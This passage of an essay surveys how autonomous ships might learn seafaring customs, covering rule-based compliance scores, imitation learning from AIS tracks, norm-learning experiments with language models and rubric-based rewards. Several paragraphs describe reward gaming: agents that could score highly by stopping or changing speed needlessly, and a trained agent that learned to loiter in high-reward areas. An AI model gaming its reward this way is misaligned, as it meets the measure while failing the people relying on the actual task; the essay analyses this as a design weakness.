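A 13° turn therefore earns a penalty of 28%. However, the published procedure ignores penalties below 30%, so on the default settings the vessel receives no penalty for a turn less than half the size that mariners expect. A separate penalty for delay grows as the vessel uses up more of the original distance before acting. A vessel that should hold her course is penalized for any turn of more than 2°, up to 50% for a turn of 30°.

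Other definitions need thresholds too. In a head-on meeting both ships must turn to starboard, but the COLREGs do not specify how close to opposite their courses must be. Woerner and colleagues use 13° by default, while *Staying on Spec* (2026) uses 10°. Suppose two ships on a collision course each see the other 12° off the bow. Under the 13° threshold both must turn, but under the 10° threshold one of them must hold its course.

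*Staying on Spec* and related work state the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), for example, once an encounter has lasted for a set time, a ship with the duty to give way must make the required manoeuvre within a second set time and be off the collision course within a third. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) turns such formulas into three measurements for every other vessel, covering collision, giving way and holding course. The notation makes the formula's meaning unambiguous, but somebody still has to choose the times.

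*An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (Heistand and Payne, 2025) uses a rubric, an idea borrowed from teachers. Its formula combines ten metrics, each between 0 and 1. The course-change metric is the angle divided by 30°, capped at 1. The speed-change metric uses 5 knots, because a smaller change is hard to see in a ship's bow wave and wake. The smallest distance between the ships counts three times, and the distance at which one crosses the other's bow counts twice. In a simulated crossing, a ship that wavered between courses and speeds before passing behind the other scored 0.74. A ship that made one obvious turn scored 0.99, although both came slightly closer than the two-mile limit.

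This rubric measures "good seamanship" only as the time a ship spends wavering between courses or speeds. Heistand and Payne deliberately leave out Rule 2 and, with it, encounters between more than two vessels. Rule 2(a) is the part of the COLREGs that refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, so the rubric measures how well a ship follows the explicit rules and captures little of the custom. They also set no pass mark. They designed the score for comparing successive versions of a ship's software, and it seems well suited to that.

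### Three ships and one meeting point

Suppose three 40-metre motor vessels approach the same point in open water at 20 knots, in clear weather. *X* is heading north, *Y* roughly south-east and *Z* roughly south-west, on courses 120° apart. Each has one vessel 30° off her starboard bow and the other 30° off her port bow. Under Rule 15, *X* must keep out of the way of *Z*, *Z* out of the way of *Y*, and *Y* out of the way of *X*. Rule 17 also requires each to hold her course and speed for the vessel on her port side, so none of them can comply with both rules.

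*Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation* (Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov, 2020) uses this encounter because scoring the ships in pairs makes little sense here. With Woerner's default settings, a 30° turn by *X* would be large enough for *Z*, but *X* would lose 50% for failing to hold course for *Y*. The evaluator can cancel that penalty, since courts accept that a ship may have to manoeuvre for another vessel. Mariners conventionally treat the encounter as a roundabout, with all three ships turning to starboard and passing round anticlockwise.

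Stankiewicz and colleagues measure the risk around each ship instead of using separate duties. A ship's domain is an off-centre ellipse that other vessels should stay out of. Its size depends on the ship's length and speed, and for these vessels the formulas give about 530 metres ahead, 310 astern, 360 to starboard and 270 to port. A larger ellipse, the arena, marks where an officer should begin to manoeuvre if there is a risk of collision. It extends one nautical mile ahead and to starboard, and half a mile astern and to port. In the table, *f* is the factor by which the domain would have to be scaled to put the other ship on its edge, and *g* is the same factor for the arena.

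| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Domain risk | r = 1 / (1 + e^(10(f − 0.5))) | How far another ship is inside the domain |
| Mutual risk | q = r₁ + r₂(1 − r₁) | Intrusion into either ship's domain |
| Collision index | C = highest q over a set period ahead | The danger if both ships hold course and speed |
| Action index | A = 1 / (1 + e^(10(g − 0.5))) | How overdue a manoeuvre is |
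| Risk from one ship | R = C × A | Danger that the ship has left late |
| Risk from all ships | Φ = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)… | The whole encounter at one moment |
| Peak score | M = 1 − Φmax | The worst moment |
| Duration score | D = 1 − average of Φ / Φmax | How briefly the risk lasted |
| Seamanship score | S = M × (1 + 0.75(2D − 1)(1 − M)) | The final mark |

The domain risk is below 0.01 when the other ship is on the edge of the domain and 0.5 when *f* is 0.5. Because *C* and *A* are multiplied, a ship that is close but on a safe course adds almost no risk. Two ships that each pose a risk of 0.5 give a combined risk of 0.75.

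Stankiewicz and colleagues simulated the encounter with two kinds of controller. In the ideal version, each ship turned 30° to starboard as soon as another reached the edge of its arena, and the score was 0.99. The other controller classified each pair of ships under the COLREGs, then looked for a course and speed to avoid a collision. It could not reconcile giving way to one ship with holding course for the other, so it delayed and wavered. Its peak score was only 0.62, but the danger was brief and the final score was 0.78. Over 100 runs with speeds and courses varied by up to 25%, the average was 0.69.

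These results show that the formula ranks a manoeuvre that mariners recommend above a hesitant one. They are weaker evidence that it can identify good seamanship when nobody knows the answer beforehand. The paper acknowledges that encounters between several ships usually have no "correct" manoeuvre to compare with.

*Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) keeps the duties and ranks them. Its program works down nine tiers. It first checks for immediate danger, then for special vessel status, poor visibility and whether the ships are in a channel, and only then checks the type of encounter. If duties still conflict, it applies legal maxims, such as the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one. In the lower tiers, it chooses a safe action, makes the required signals and records the reasoning. Each rule is written as a short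 logical statement, so the program can list every rule that led to a manoeuvre.

One of their own examples also has three vessels. An autonomous cargo ship must give way to a tanker on her starboard side, but there is shoal water to starboard and a fishing vessel to port. Rule 18 gives the fishing vessel priority, so the program ranks the duty to the fishing vessel above the duty to the tanker. The cargo ship slows substantially and turns slightly to starboard.

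In the roundabout, no ship has special status and there is no channel, so both of *X*'s duties come from the crossing rules, and the published statements do not rank one duty above the other. The program would have to move on to the tier for safe action. If it slowed down, as it did for the fishing vessel, and the other two ships did the same, all three would still arrive together, but later.

A controller that searched for the highest seamanship score would do better, since it could find the early turn to starboard. But the score would be almost the same if all three ships turned 30° to port instead, because they would still pass about half a mile apart, well outside one another's domains, and the formula has no term for the direction of a turn. The ships do need to choose the same direction, because if *X* turned to port while *Y* turned to starboard, they would be heading straight for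 each other.

### What is lost, and what a reader can check

Many of the numbers in these systems are guesses. Stankiewicz and colleagues say that they set the size of the arena arbitrarily and chose other values by tuning. In their ideal manoeuvre, the ships turn just under two minutes before they would collide. This counts as "early" only because the arena extends no more than about a mile from the ship. That margin may be safe for small, agile vessels, but it is much shorter than Salter's 12 minutes, and an officer on another ship might already have acted. Even a score as precise as 0.99 depends on an engineer's opinion of when a seaman would turn.

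Attempts to list customs leave some out. Woerner and colleagues mention the "Law of Gross Tonnage", under which small craft generally stay out of the way of large ships even when the rules give the small craft priority, but their compliance score has no term for it. Verma and colleagues' tree includes Rule 2(a) only as a duty to record the reasoning. None of these systems would detect an officer's failure to let out more anchor chain as the wind rose, because they all start from an encounter with another vessel. Better test scenarios can fill some of the gaps. MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026) describes a Dutch institute's project that chose scenarios using both experienced seafarers' judgment and records of ship movements.

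An agent can also score well without doing what the score is meant to encourage. If the three ships in the roundabout all stopped a mile apart, they would get nearly full marks for seamanship, but they would never reach port. In Heistand and Payne's formula, a ship that turns clearly and keeps her speed gets no points for speed, so she can score at most 12/13, or 0.92. An agent that learned from this formula would have a reason to change speed by 5 knots in every encounter, even when that didn't help. In Heistand and Payne's own example of a good manoeuvre, the ship kept her speed and scored 0.99, so they presumably made an exception that the formula omits.

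The best reply to these criticisms is that writing a custom down lets anyone check and criticize it. Heistand and Payne point out that because their method is open, others can change the formulas or the weights and recalculate the scores from the same data. A mariner who reads Woerner's settings can object that a 13° turn is too small. Legal reasoning written as a program can be checked in the same way. In another of Verma and colleagues' examples, a deep cargo ship in a narrow channel holds her course while a ferry crosses from starboard, because the program gives priority to a ship constrained by her draught. A lawyer could answer that under Rule 8(f)(iii), a vessel whose passage others must not impede still has to obey the steering rules once there is a risk of collision. A programmer could add that one printed line has a variable where the cargo ship's name should be, so the program treats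 the ferry as constrained by her draught too.

A neural network trained on ship tracks might make the same mistakes, but its critics could not point to a written line as the cause. With a written rule, they can also raise these objections before any ship sails with it, whereas the owners of *Alexandra 1* waited seven years to learn when she should have turned. These are strong reasons to write down as much of a custom as possible, particularly the parts that set a minimum, such as a turn that the other ship can see. Writing rules helps less with the parts that nobody thought to write down, which a developer has to find by watching what mariners do or asking them about particular cases.

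## What can an agent learn by observing practitioners?

Ships' officers turn, slow down and keep their distance many thousands of times a day, mostly without explaining why, and many of these manoeuvres leave a record. Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course every few seconds or minutes. Port authorities and companies store these signals, so a developer who wants an agent to learn the customs of the sea can start with a very large sample of what officers do.

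### Copying the record

Imitation learning means learning from practitioners' examples. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to maximise the sum of log *p(a | s)* over all recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a*. The logarithm heavily penalises the model for giving almost no probability to an action that a practitioner took.

Suppose that in 1,000 crossings between similar ships in open water, the ship that gives way passes the other at 1.0 nautical mile in 700 cases and at 0.4 in 300. A model that learns these probabilities and acts on them will reproduce the close pass in about three crossings out of ten. A model trained to output a single distance with the smallest squared error will settle on the average, 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 miles, which no ship chose. That average is harmless, but if half the ships had turned 30° to port and half 30° to starboard, the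 average would be to carry straight on. Neither model learns whether officers tolerate a pass at 0.4 miles or whether a court would call it negligent.

Copying also lets errors build up once the agent is steering. The record contains only situations that officers got into. A small error takes the ship slightly outside those situations, where the model's next action is a poorer guess.

*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can learn to steer ships by imitating recorded traffic. It used about 141 million AIS ship-tracking records from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait in 2024, with the first nine months for training and the last three for testing. In four anchorage areas, a model took over one large cargo ship or tanker at a time and steered it every ten seconds towards the place where the real ship had anchored or left the area. The other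 ships repeated their recorded movements. With the better of two imitation methods, the ship reached its goal in 78 to 93% of runs, depending on the area, but its hull overlapped another ship's in 20 to 45% of runs.

Some of those collisions might not have happened at sea, because a recorded ship cannot get out of the way. But the figures for one area imply that roughly five in six collisions there were with ships at anchor. Further training with rewards raised arrivals in that area from 89 to 97% but left the collision rate at about 20%. A model that forecast the whole track in advance stayed closer to the human track than the imitation method did, with an average error of 17 metres against 23, but it reached its goal only 53% of the time. Pham and colleagues defined good conduct by arrival, clearance from other ships, plausible motion and resemblance to the record, and did not score compliance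 with the COLREGs.

### Inferring what officers want

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the recorded actions to a reward that would make them sensible. The hope is that an agent which has learned what officers were trying to achieve can work out what to do in conditions they never met. The maximum-entropy version assumes that people usually, though not always, choose well:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

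- τ is a trajectory, the whole sequence of positions and actions in a passage.
- R(τ) is its total reward. In the simplest version this is a weighted sum, θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, where each *f* is something measurable, such as the distance sailed or the closest approach to another ship, and each θ is a weight that the method has to learn.
- The exponential makes every value positive and turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.
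- Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Many distributions would match the officers' averages for features such as distance sailed and closest approach. The model uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages. Training raises a feature's weight when the officers' average for that feature is higher than the model's, and lowers it when the officers' average is lower, until the two averages match.

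If the 1,000 crossings differ only in passing distance, the method gives a pass at 1.0 mile a reward ln(700/300), or about 0.85, higher than a pass at 0.4 miles. This is the original count in another form. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the probabilities, so the method can recover how much officers prefer one distance to the other but not whether either is good enough. An absolute prohibition on passing at 0.4 miles would need a reward of minus infinity, which a single pass at that distance rules out.

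Rewards learned from observation can also guide agents badly. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) studied route choice on 3,186 Arctic voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers. Of the rewards they compared on route realism, the weighted-sum reward produced the most realistic routes. But when they trained a new agent to maximise it, the agent reached its destination in at most 38.5% of runs, and that rate fell to 17.5% as the agent learned to loiter in high-reward areas. Agents trained on more flexible rewards arrived in about 59% of runs or more, but some of the routes computed directly from those rewards were 12 to 14 times too long.

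The method also depends on what the developer assumes about the people in the record. *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk* (2026) infers trade-offs from ships' speeds in the US Arctic, assuming that operators choose a speed to minimise the risk of the transit. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much weight operators give to different hazards, but it could not reveal that they were careless, because the assumption rules that out.

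### Three studies of encounters

*Collision Avoidance Pattern with Collective Wisdom* (2025) tries to extract officers' shared knowledge from 2,228,774 position records, collected over three summers in a 20-by-20-mile square of open sea off the Yangtze estuary. A program found 1,658 encounters in which ships were due to pass within 1.5 miles, then looked for sustained turns and kept 827 cases of avoidance. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, divided them by the other ship's distance and bearing. The result is a map of recommended turns to port or starboard.

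The study in effect kept a common departure from the rules and dropped a rare one. Rule 14 tells ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, and officers always did so when the ships were more than 4.6 miles apart. At shorter distances, most turned to port if the other ship was slightly to starboard. The study argues that so many officers could not have done this by accident and that the port turn is safer at close range, and it includes the turn in the map. In crossings, 37 ships that should have held their course had to act because the other ship did not. Of these, 35 turned to starboard and two to port, and the study leaves out the two as accidental.

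The argument for the port turn has some merit, because two ships that are already to starboard of each other must cross paths if both turn to starboard. But a port turn works only if both ships make it. If the other officer follows Rule 14 and turns to starboard, the two ships will turn towards the same side. Also, at 15 knots each, ships 4.6 miles apart meet in about nine minutes, which is less than Salter's 12 minutes for a ship of about 200 metres. Some of these port turns may show what officers do after waiting too long.

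In *Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation*, Ishii and Tamaru (2026) took 821,972 samples of head-on and nearly head-on encounters from one week of AIS data on ships at least 80 metres long off eastern Japan. In 36% of the samples, the ships went on to pass starboard to starboard, the result expected from a port turn. The 36% is not a violation rate, because each encounter contributed a sample every 30 seconds and some ships may already have been on course to pass safely on that side.

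Ishii and Tamaru's model first estimates the probability of passing on each side and then a distribution of passing distances. A simple version predicted the side correctly 91% of the time. The choice was most uncertain when the ships were already due to pass starboard to starboard at about 0.12 miles. Ishii and Tamaru want the other ships in a simulator to behave realistically when developers test an autonomous ship, and they do not present this behavior as good conduct. Frequencies are the right thing to learn for that purpose because an autonomous ship has to expect what other officers do, including things they shouldn't do.

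*Enhancing collision avoidance in mixed waterborne transport* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent meant to behave like the ships it learned from. The researchers extracted 1,587 pairs of ships in potential conflict from two weeks of traffic around Rotterdam. A neural network compressed each encounter into a short list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted the lists into four "navigational preferences". Some ships kept a low speed and a steady course, some adjusted gradually, some accelerated through the encounter, and some made large changes close to the other ship. A second network uses these groups to predict the path a human would take, and the autonomous ship follows that path unless a separate planner detects a risk of collision.

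Over 20 minutes, the prediction accounted for 85% of the variation in the ships' movements, compared with 71 to 75% for four simpler models. Song and colleagues value human-like conduct because it helps officers on nearby ships understand what the autonomous ship is doing, which is a real advantage in traffic. But their method treats a late, abrupt manoeuvre as one of four preferences, although Rule 8 requires action in ample time.

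### Why frequency is not obligation

Several different histories could have produced the same record of the invented crossings. The 300 close passes may have been by ferries, and everyone on the route is used to them. In that case, 0.4 miles is an accepted local custom. Or the officers on those ships may have noticed the other vessel late, and any master who had been watching would have reprimanded them. Then passing at 0.4 miles breaks a custom. Or the 700 may have passed at 1.0 mile only because their companies set the radar alarm at that distance, and nobody would have minded 0.6. Then 1.0 mile isn't a custom at all, because nobody holds anyone else to it.

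More detailed data would help with part of this. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues found that ships differed a good deal in speed, but most of the difference disappeared when they compared ships on the same route. Ice explained much of what might have looked like differences in captains' temperaments. A developer who added the type of ship, the visibility and the width of the channel to the 1,000 crossings might find out when officers pass at 0.4 miles, but that would leave open whether they may do so.

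Frequency is still evidence of what the trade accepts, because officers who regularly frighten one another will hear complaints. A habit that nearly everyone has kept for years is therefore probably accepted. The inference is strongest where almost everyone does the same thing and mistakes are quickly obvious. It is weak for a precaution against a rare disaster, because officers can neglect the precaution for years without consequence.

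### What the tracks leave out

A ship's track does not include the officer's reasons, so a port turn made to avoid immediate danger, as Rule 2(b) of the collision regulations permits, can look exactly like a mistake. Doctors' notes often explain why the doctor chose a treatment, but doctors also write them with insurers and possible lawsuits in mind.

Many precautions leave no trace in ship-tracking data. On the foggy coast, a ship doing 18 knots broadcasts the same signals whether the master is on the bridge or asleep, so an agent trained on ship tracks would miss the one custom that officers there enforced. It would also miss an extra lookout or an engine kept ready. The wooden boats would be missing too if they carried no transmitter. The Yangtze study used data from months when fishing was banned, to keep out small and poorly equipped fishing vessels. Its program also detected only turns,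 so an officer who avoided a collision by slowing down would not appear among the 827 cases.

Observation provides few examples of emergencies. Only 21 of the cases involved a ship acting because the vessel overtaking her had failed to keep clear, and those ships waited until the other vessel was 0.8 to 1.3 miles away. Twenty-one examples from one area of sea in summer give an agent very little to learn from.

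### Textbooks, accident reports and judgments

Language models learn from a trade's writing, which contains much of what ship tracks leave out. A textbook can explain why the officer should call the master in fog. An accident report can state that a ship's speed was too high, even if every other ship on the coast was going as fast. A judgment can record what each side's witnesses thought and which view the court accepted. A model trained on such texts may learn that a common practice is wrong, which it could not learn from any number of tracks alone.

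However, these texts are a skewed sample. Investigators write reports when something has gone wrong, not when an officer slows down and arrives safely, and courts write judgments when the parties could not agree. If officers tend to call each other by radio in difficult encounters, radio calls will appear in many collision reports even if they prevent more collisions than they cause. Someone who read only the reports could easily conclude that radio calls are dangerous. Customs that nobody disputes may hardly appear in judgments, as with the trade usages in Bernstein's court cases. Investigators also write with hindsight. They know which of the officer's ten small decisions mattered, and may describe a danger as obvious when it was not obvious at the time.

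Textbooks have the opposite bias, since they describe how careful people work when they have time. They are also often as vague as the rules, so a model can read repeatedly that ships should act early without learning how many minutes that means for a given ship.

Old law also stays in print. Two English courts explained at length why the crossing rules did not apply to *Alexandra 1*, and the Supreme Court then held that they did. Training a model to predict the next word does not automatically give the Supreme Court's judgment more weight than the two earlier ones. A capable model can learn from other texts which court prevails, but it has to apply that knowledge every time, including when a textbook gives the older view without mentioning the case.

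Accident reports and ship tracks are more useful together. *Development of collision-case-based testing scenarios for validating autonomous ship collision-avoidance algorithms* (Lee, Namgung and Kim, 2025) combines the AIS tracks from 19 collisions investigated in Korea, 12 in the open sea and seven in port, with the visibility, wind, waves and current at the time. The study then swaps the ships' roles and positions to produce more test scenarios, including some where the navigation rules cannot be strictly applied. Because all 19 cases ended in collision, they show which situations are dangerous better than they show what a good officer does in them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the scenarios as an addition to tests under normal conditions.

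### Better demonstrators and added rules

One remedy is to choose whom the agent copies. Osaka Metropolitan University describes a navigation model that learned from the manoeuvres of *Fukae-Maru*, a Kobe University training ship that sails the crowded Seto Inland Sea. Takefumi Higaki, who leads the group, had earlier applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to experienced captains in *Investigation and Imitation of Human Captains' Maneuver Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Higaki, Hashimoto and Yoshioka, 2022). This approach is sensible because it adds something the tracks lack, a judgment that these captains are worth copying. However, the sample is much smaller and narrower, and what suits a training ship may not suit a loaded tanker.

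Selecting examples by outcome is easier but excludes fewer bad examples. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) mentions a collision-avoidance model for uncrewed vessels that learned from successful encounters. If success means that the ships did not collide, all 1,000 of the invented crossings and nearly every careless watch count as successful.

Removing unusual tracks could make matters worse. UNIST's *Risk-Aware Imitation Learning with Environmental Context for AIS* (2025) points out that models without weather data often mistake a manoeuvre to avoid a hazard for an anomaly. On the foggy coast, the unusual tracks are those of the ten officers in a hundred who slowed down, so removing them would leave only the tracks of officers who did not.

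Developers can also combine what an agent has learned with explicit rules. Pham and colleagues added a layer that forecasts the movements of nearby ships and checks whether the model's next few actions would cause a collision. If so, it substitutes a turn, a slower speed or another safe action. Collisions fell to between 1 and 3% of runs, and the agent reached its destination almost as often as before. The reduction in collisions disappeared when the positions of other ships were wrong by 10 metres or more. The layer also enforces only the rule against collisions, and the agent still passed other ships much closer than human officers did. In the most dangerous of the four areas, the typical closest clearance was 76 metres for the real ships, 8.5 for the imitation model and 32 with the layer added.

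Krasowski and Althoff (2024) took a stricter approach that gives the law priority. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, they wrote the main collision rules in temporal logic and let their agent choose only actions that a program had verified as compliant. In their tests, the agent never collided or broke a formalised rule, while agents without the restriction frequently did both. They studied only encounters between two ships, which avoids conflicts like the one in the roundabout.

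Their agent learned from rewards, but an agent that copies officers could be restricted in the same way. The rules would exclude forbidden actions, and the agent would use the officers' tracks to choose among the rest, including in crowded encounters that the rules don't cover. For the 1,000 crossings, a minimum distance of half a mile would eliminate every close pass and leave the agent the other 700 to learn from. Somebody would still have to decide whether half a mile was the right minimum, and would need to know what officers think of a ship that passes at 0.4 miles.

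## What can an agent learn from practitioners' judgments and sanctions?

Officers who think a pass at 0.4 miles is too close often say so. The other ship may complain by radio, the master may reprimand the officer on watch, and colleagues ashore may call it bad seamanship. Unlike ship tracks, these reactions mark an act as acceptable or unacceptable. The 300 close passes in the invented record did not show whether officers may pass at that distance, but a few reprimands from different masters would largely settle the question.

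An agent could learn from practitioners' reactions the way a newcomer does, by working among them and noticing what they object to. Developers could also collect practitioners' judgments beforehand and train the agent on them.

### Norms as behaviour that a group enforces

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) use a model of norms based on punishment, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with the political scientist Barry Weingast. In this model, a group has a norm when its members share a view of which behaviour is wrong and can expect one another to punish it. Punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusal to cooperate. The people who punish need not be the victims, and they apply the group's view of what is wrong, whatever their own. A shipowner who won't hire a master known for close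 passes is enforcing a norm in this sense, even if none of the passes endangered the owner's ships.

A small group may never have stated what it counts as wrong, so a newcomer can learn this only by watching what people do and punish, or by asking them. Larger groups disagree more and come to need a recognised body to settle the question. Courts do this for ships' officers. They can also change the answer, as the UK Supreme Court did when it applied the crossing rules to *Alexandra 1*.

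The essay concludes that AI agents need normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. It argues that knowledge stored during training is not enough, because norms differ between groups and keep changing. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues similarly against relying on written constitutions or on preferences extracted from people. The argument is convincing for local customs that a textbook is unlikely to contain, such as the fast-ferry crew's habit of keeping out of everyone's way. For customs that textbooks and judgments describe well, stored knowledge may be nearly enough.

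### Forty-eight rules and one refusal

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield (2026), tested whether language models have this ability. They built a small community in which agents debated difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established members, both running GPT-5-nano, followed a secret rule that the newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, did not know. If the newcomer's message obeyed the rule, the members shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. If not, they replied "No response" without explaining what was wrong.

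The 48 rules were arbitrary so that no model could have learned them in training. Some required a symbol, such as a star or a lightning bolt, or an exact number of paragraphs. Others required an invented word, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer went through 50 questions, with three rounds of debate on each. It mostly watched at first and mostly took part later.

A memory of the last ten debates did not help much. The newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30%, and even Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model, rarely followed the rule with memory alone. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, a "normative module", which edited each message before the newcomer sent it. They compared four designs:

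- Direct Edit gives a model the members' past conversations and asks it to make the newcomer's message match their patterns.
- Infer + Edit has the model describe the rule in a sentence or two, then edit the message to obey it.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe and enforce.
- Contrastive compares the members' own messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal.

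The results depended heavily on the model inside the module. Messages followed the rule 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design, with 61% of messages following the rule. Describing the rule first worked well with Gemma 4 31B (63%) but poorly with Qwen3 8B (6%) and GPT-5 Nano (12%). Success also varied between nearly identical rules. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B opened its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required that word, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the required word.

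To test whether the models could tell a rule from a habit, the researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The modules that followed the rule best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the rule. In one test the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The module's description of the rule included it but added a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", which were only habits.

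The newcomer kept copying even when this hurt its performance. In another test, members had long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, while the newcomer had a limit of 200 words. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, but in an experiment that Wynn and colleagues cite, they copied less when they lost something by doing so.

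Some of this copying is close to what the researchers asked for. In Direct Edit, they told the model to match the members' "communication patterns" and mentioned neither a rule nor a refusal, so a person with the same instructions might well add the star. The Contrastive module is a fairer test, because they asked it for the smallest rule that explains the refusals. It still copied some habits, but fewer than Direct Edit did.

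### Learning from a red cross

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another study that Hadfield co-wrote, used stronger models. It places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar space, drawn as a grid, with six to ten agents in all. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The space also has one of 50 arbitrary rules, which may close a marked area, require a zigzag queue or reserve a door for agents in shirts of one colour. The simulation lets agents break the rule, but marks those that do with a red cross that everyone can see.

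The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule and writes down its current belief at each step. It then uses its final belief on new errands, where the shortest route always breaks the rule. It succeeds only if it finishes the errand without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Success in the familiar layout | Success in new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
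| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 4.0% |
| Best human on each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rule in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually obey the rule once it knew it, so its main difficulty was finding out the rule. The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because 50 people tried two rules each from a set of 25, and Li and colleagues counted only the best of the roughly four attempts at each rule. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and a typical person is therefore probably smaller than 33 points, and newer models may have narrowed it.

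The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent receive a red cross, and hardly at all after they saw agents behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this belief for 56 steps, while other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being punished. It gave up the belief only when it received a red cross itself. Human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or from both watching others and their own experience.

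This may be partly because the models had a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps of ordinary behaviour. However, there were 173 moves in 56 steps, or about three per step, so those ten steps usually contained roughly 30 counterexamples. The limited memory also cannot explain why the models learned less from other agents' violations, because those stayed on the record.

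Li and colleagues also tested whether habits would mislead a model. They took the eight rules GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. This is a better result than in *Reading the Room*, but the model was stronger and the researchers had picked rules it could already learn. The feedback was also more specific, since a red cross identifies the offending move, while "No response" could refer to anything in a message.

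Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. Training raised its success rate from 0 to only 13.7% at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### From invented rules to a profession

Professional customs should be easier to learn in one respect, because most have a purpose. A model that knows why fog is dangerous can guess that an officer should call the master, but it could not guess "gramblix" from anything it knew. A few customs are partly arbitrary, though. In the three-ship roundabout, the most important thing is that all the ships turn the same way, and an officer has to learn that they turn to starboard.

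Sanctions are harder to learn from in a profession than in *NormGym*, where they are immediate, public and always correct. On the foggy coast, usually nobody finds out that the master was asleep. A doctor whose colleagues stop referring patients may never learn why, much like the newcomer who keeps receiving "No response". An agent that learns mainly from its own violations also has to commit them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with patients. Learning from other people's mistakes would be much safer, and professions have an advantage over *NormGym* here, because courts and accident investigators identify the fault and give their reasons in writing.

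An agent with perfect normative competence would still learn only the enforced practice. In the foggy coast example, that means calling the master but keeping to 18 knots. To learn the competent practice, the agent needs experts' judgments of what good work requires.

### Comparisons and criteria

Developers often collect such judgments as comparisons. An expert sees two answers or actions and picks the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the choices. A common formula is:

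P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here *r* is the reward the model learns for each option. If 80 of 100 officers prefer a pass at 1.0 mile to one at 0.4 miles, the rewards differ by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. The officers don't have to explain their choice. But they would give the same answer whether they would tolerate a pass at 0.4 miles or report it, so a developer who wants the minimum standard has to ask about each pass separately.

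Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, mention two other weaknesses. Reward models need a great many comparisons, and they tend to pick up superficial features such as an answer's length or format. Gunjal and colleagues use rubrics instead. Each question has its own rubric, and a judge, itself a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

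Each *c* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each *w* is its weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding common errors 0.9. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the second version in medicine with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations for which doctors wrote the criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Gunjal's team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

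| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's mark from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

On this test, the model learned much more from doctors' criteria than from expert answers. The comparison gives rubrics an advantage, because the test also scores answers by doctors' criteria. The last row suggests that doctors may not need to write every criterion themselves if a model has a good answer to work from.

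### One criterion, from expert to reward

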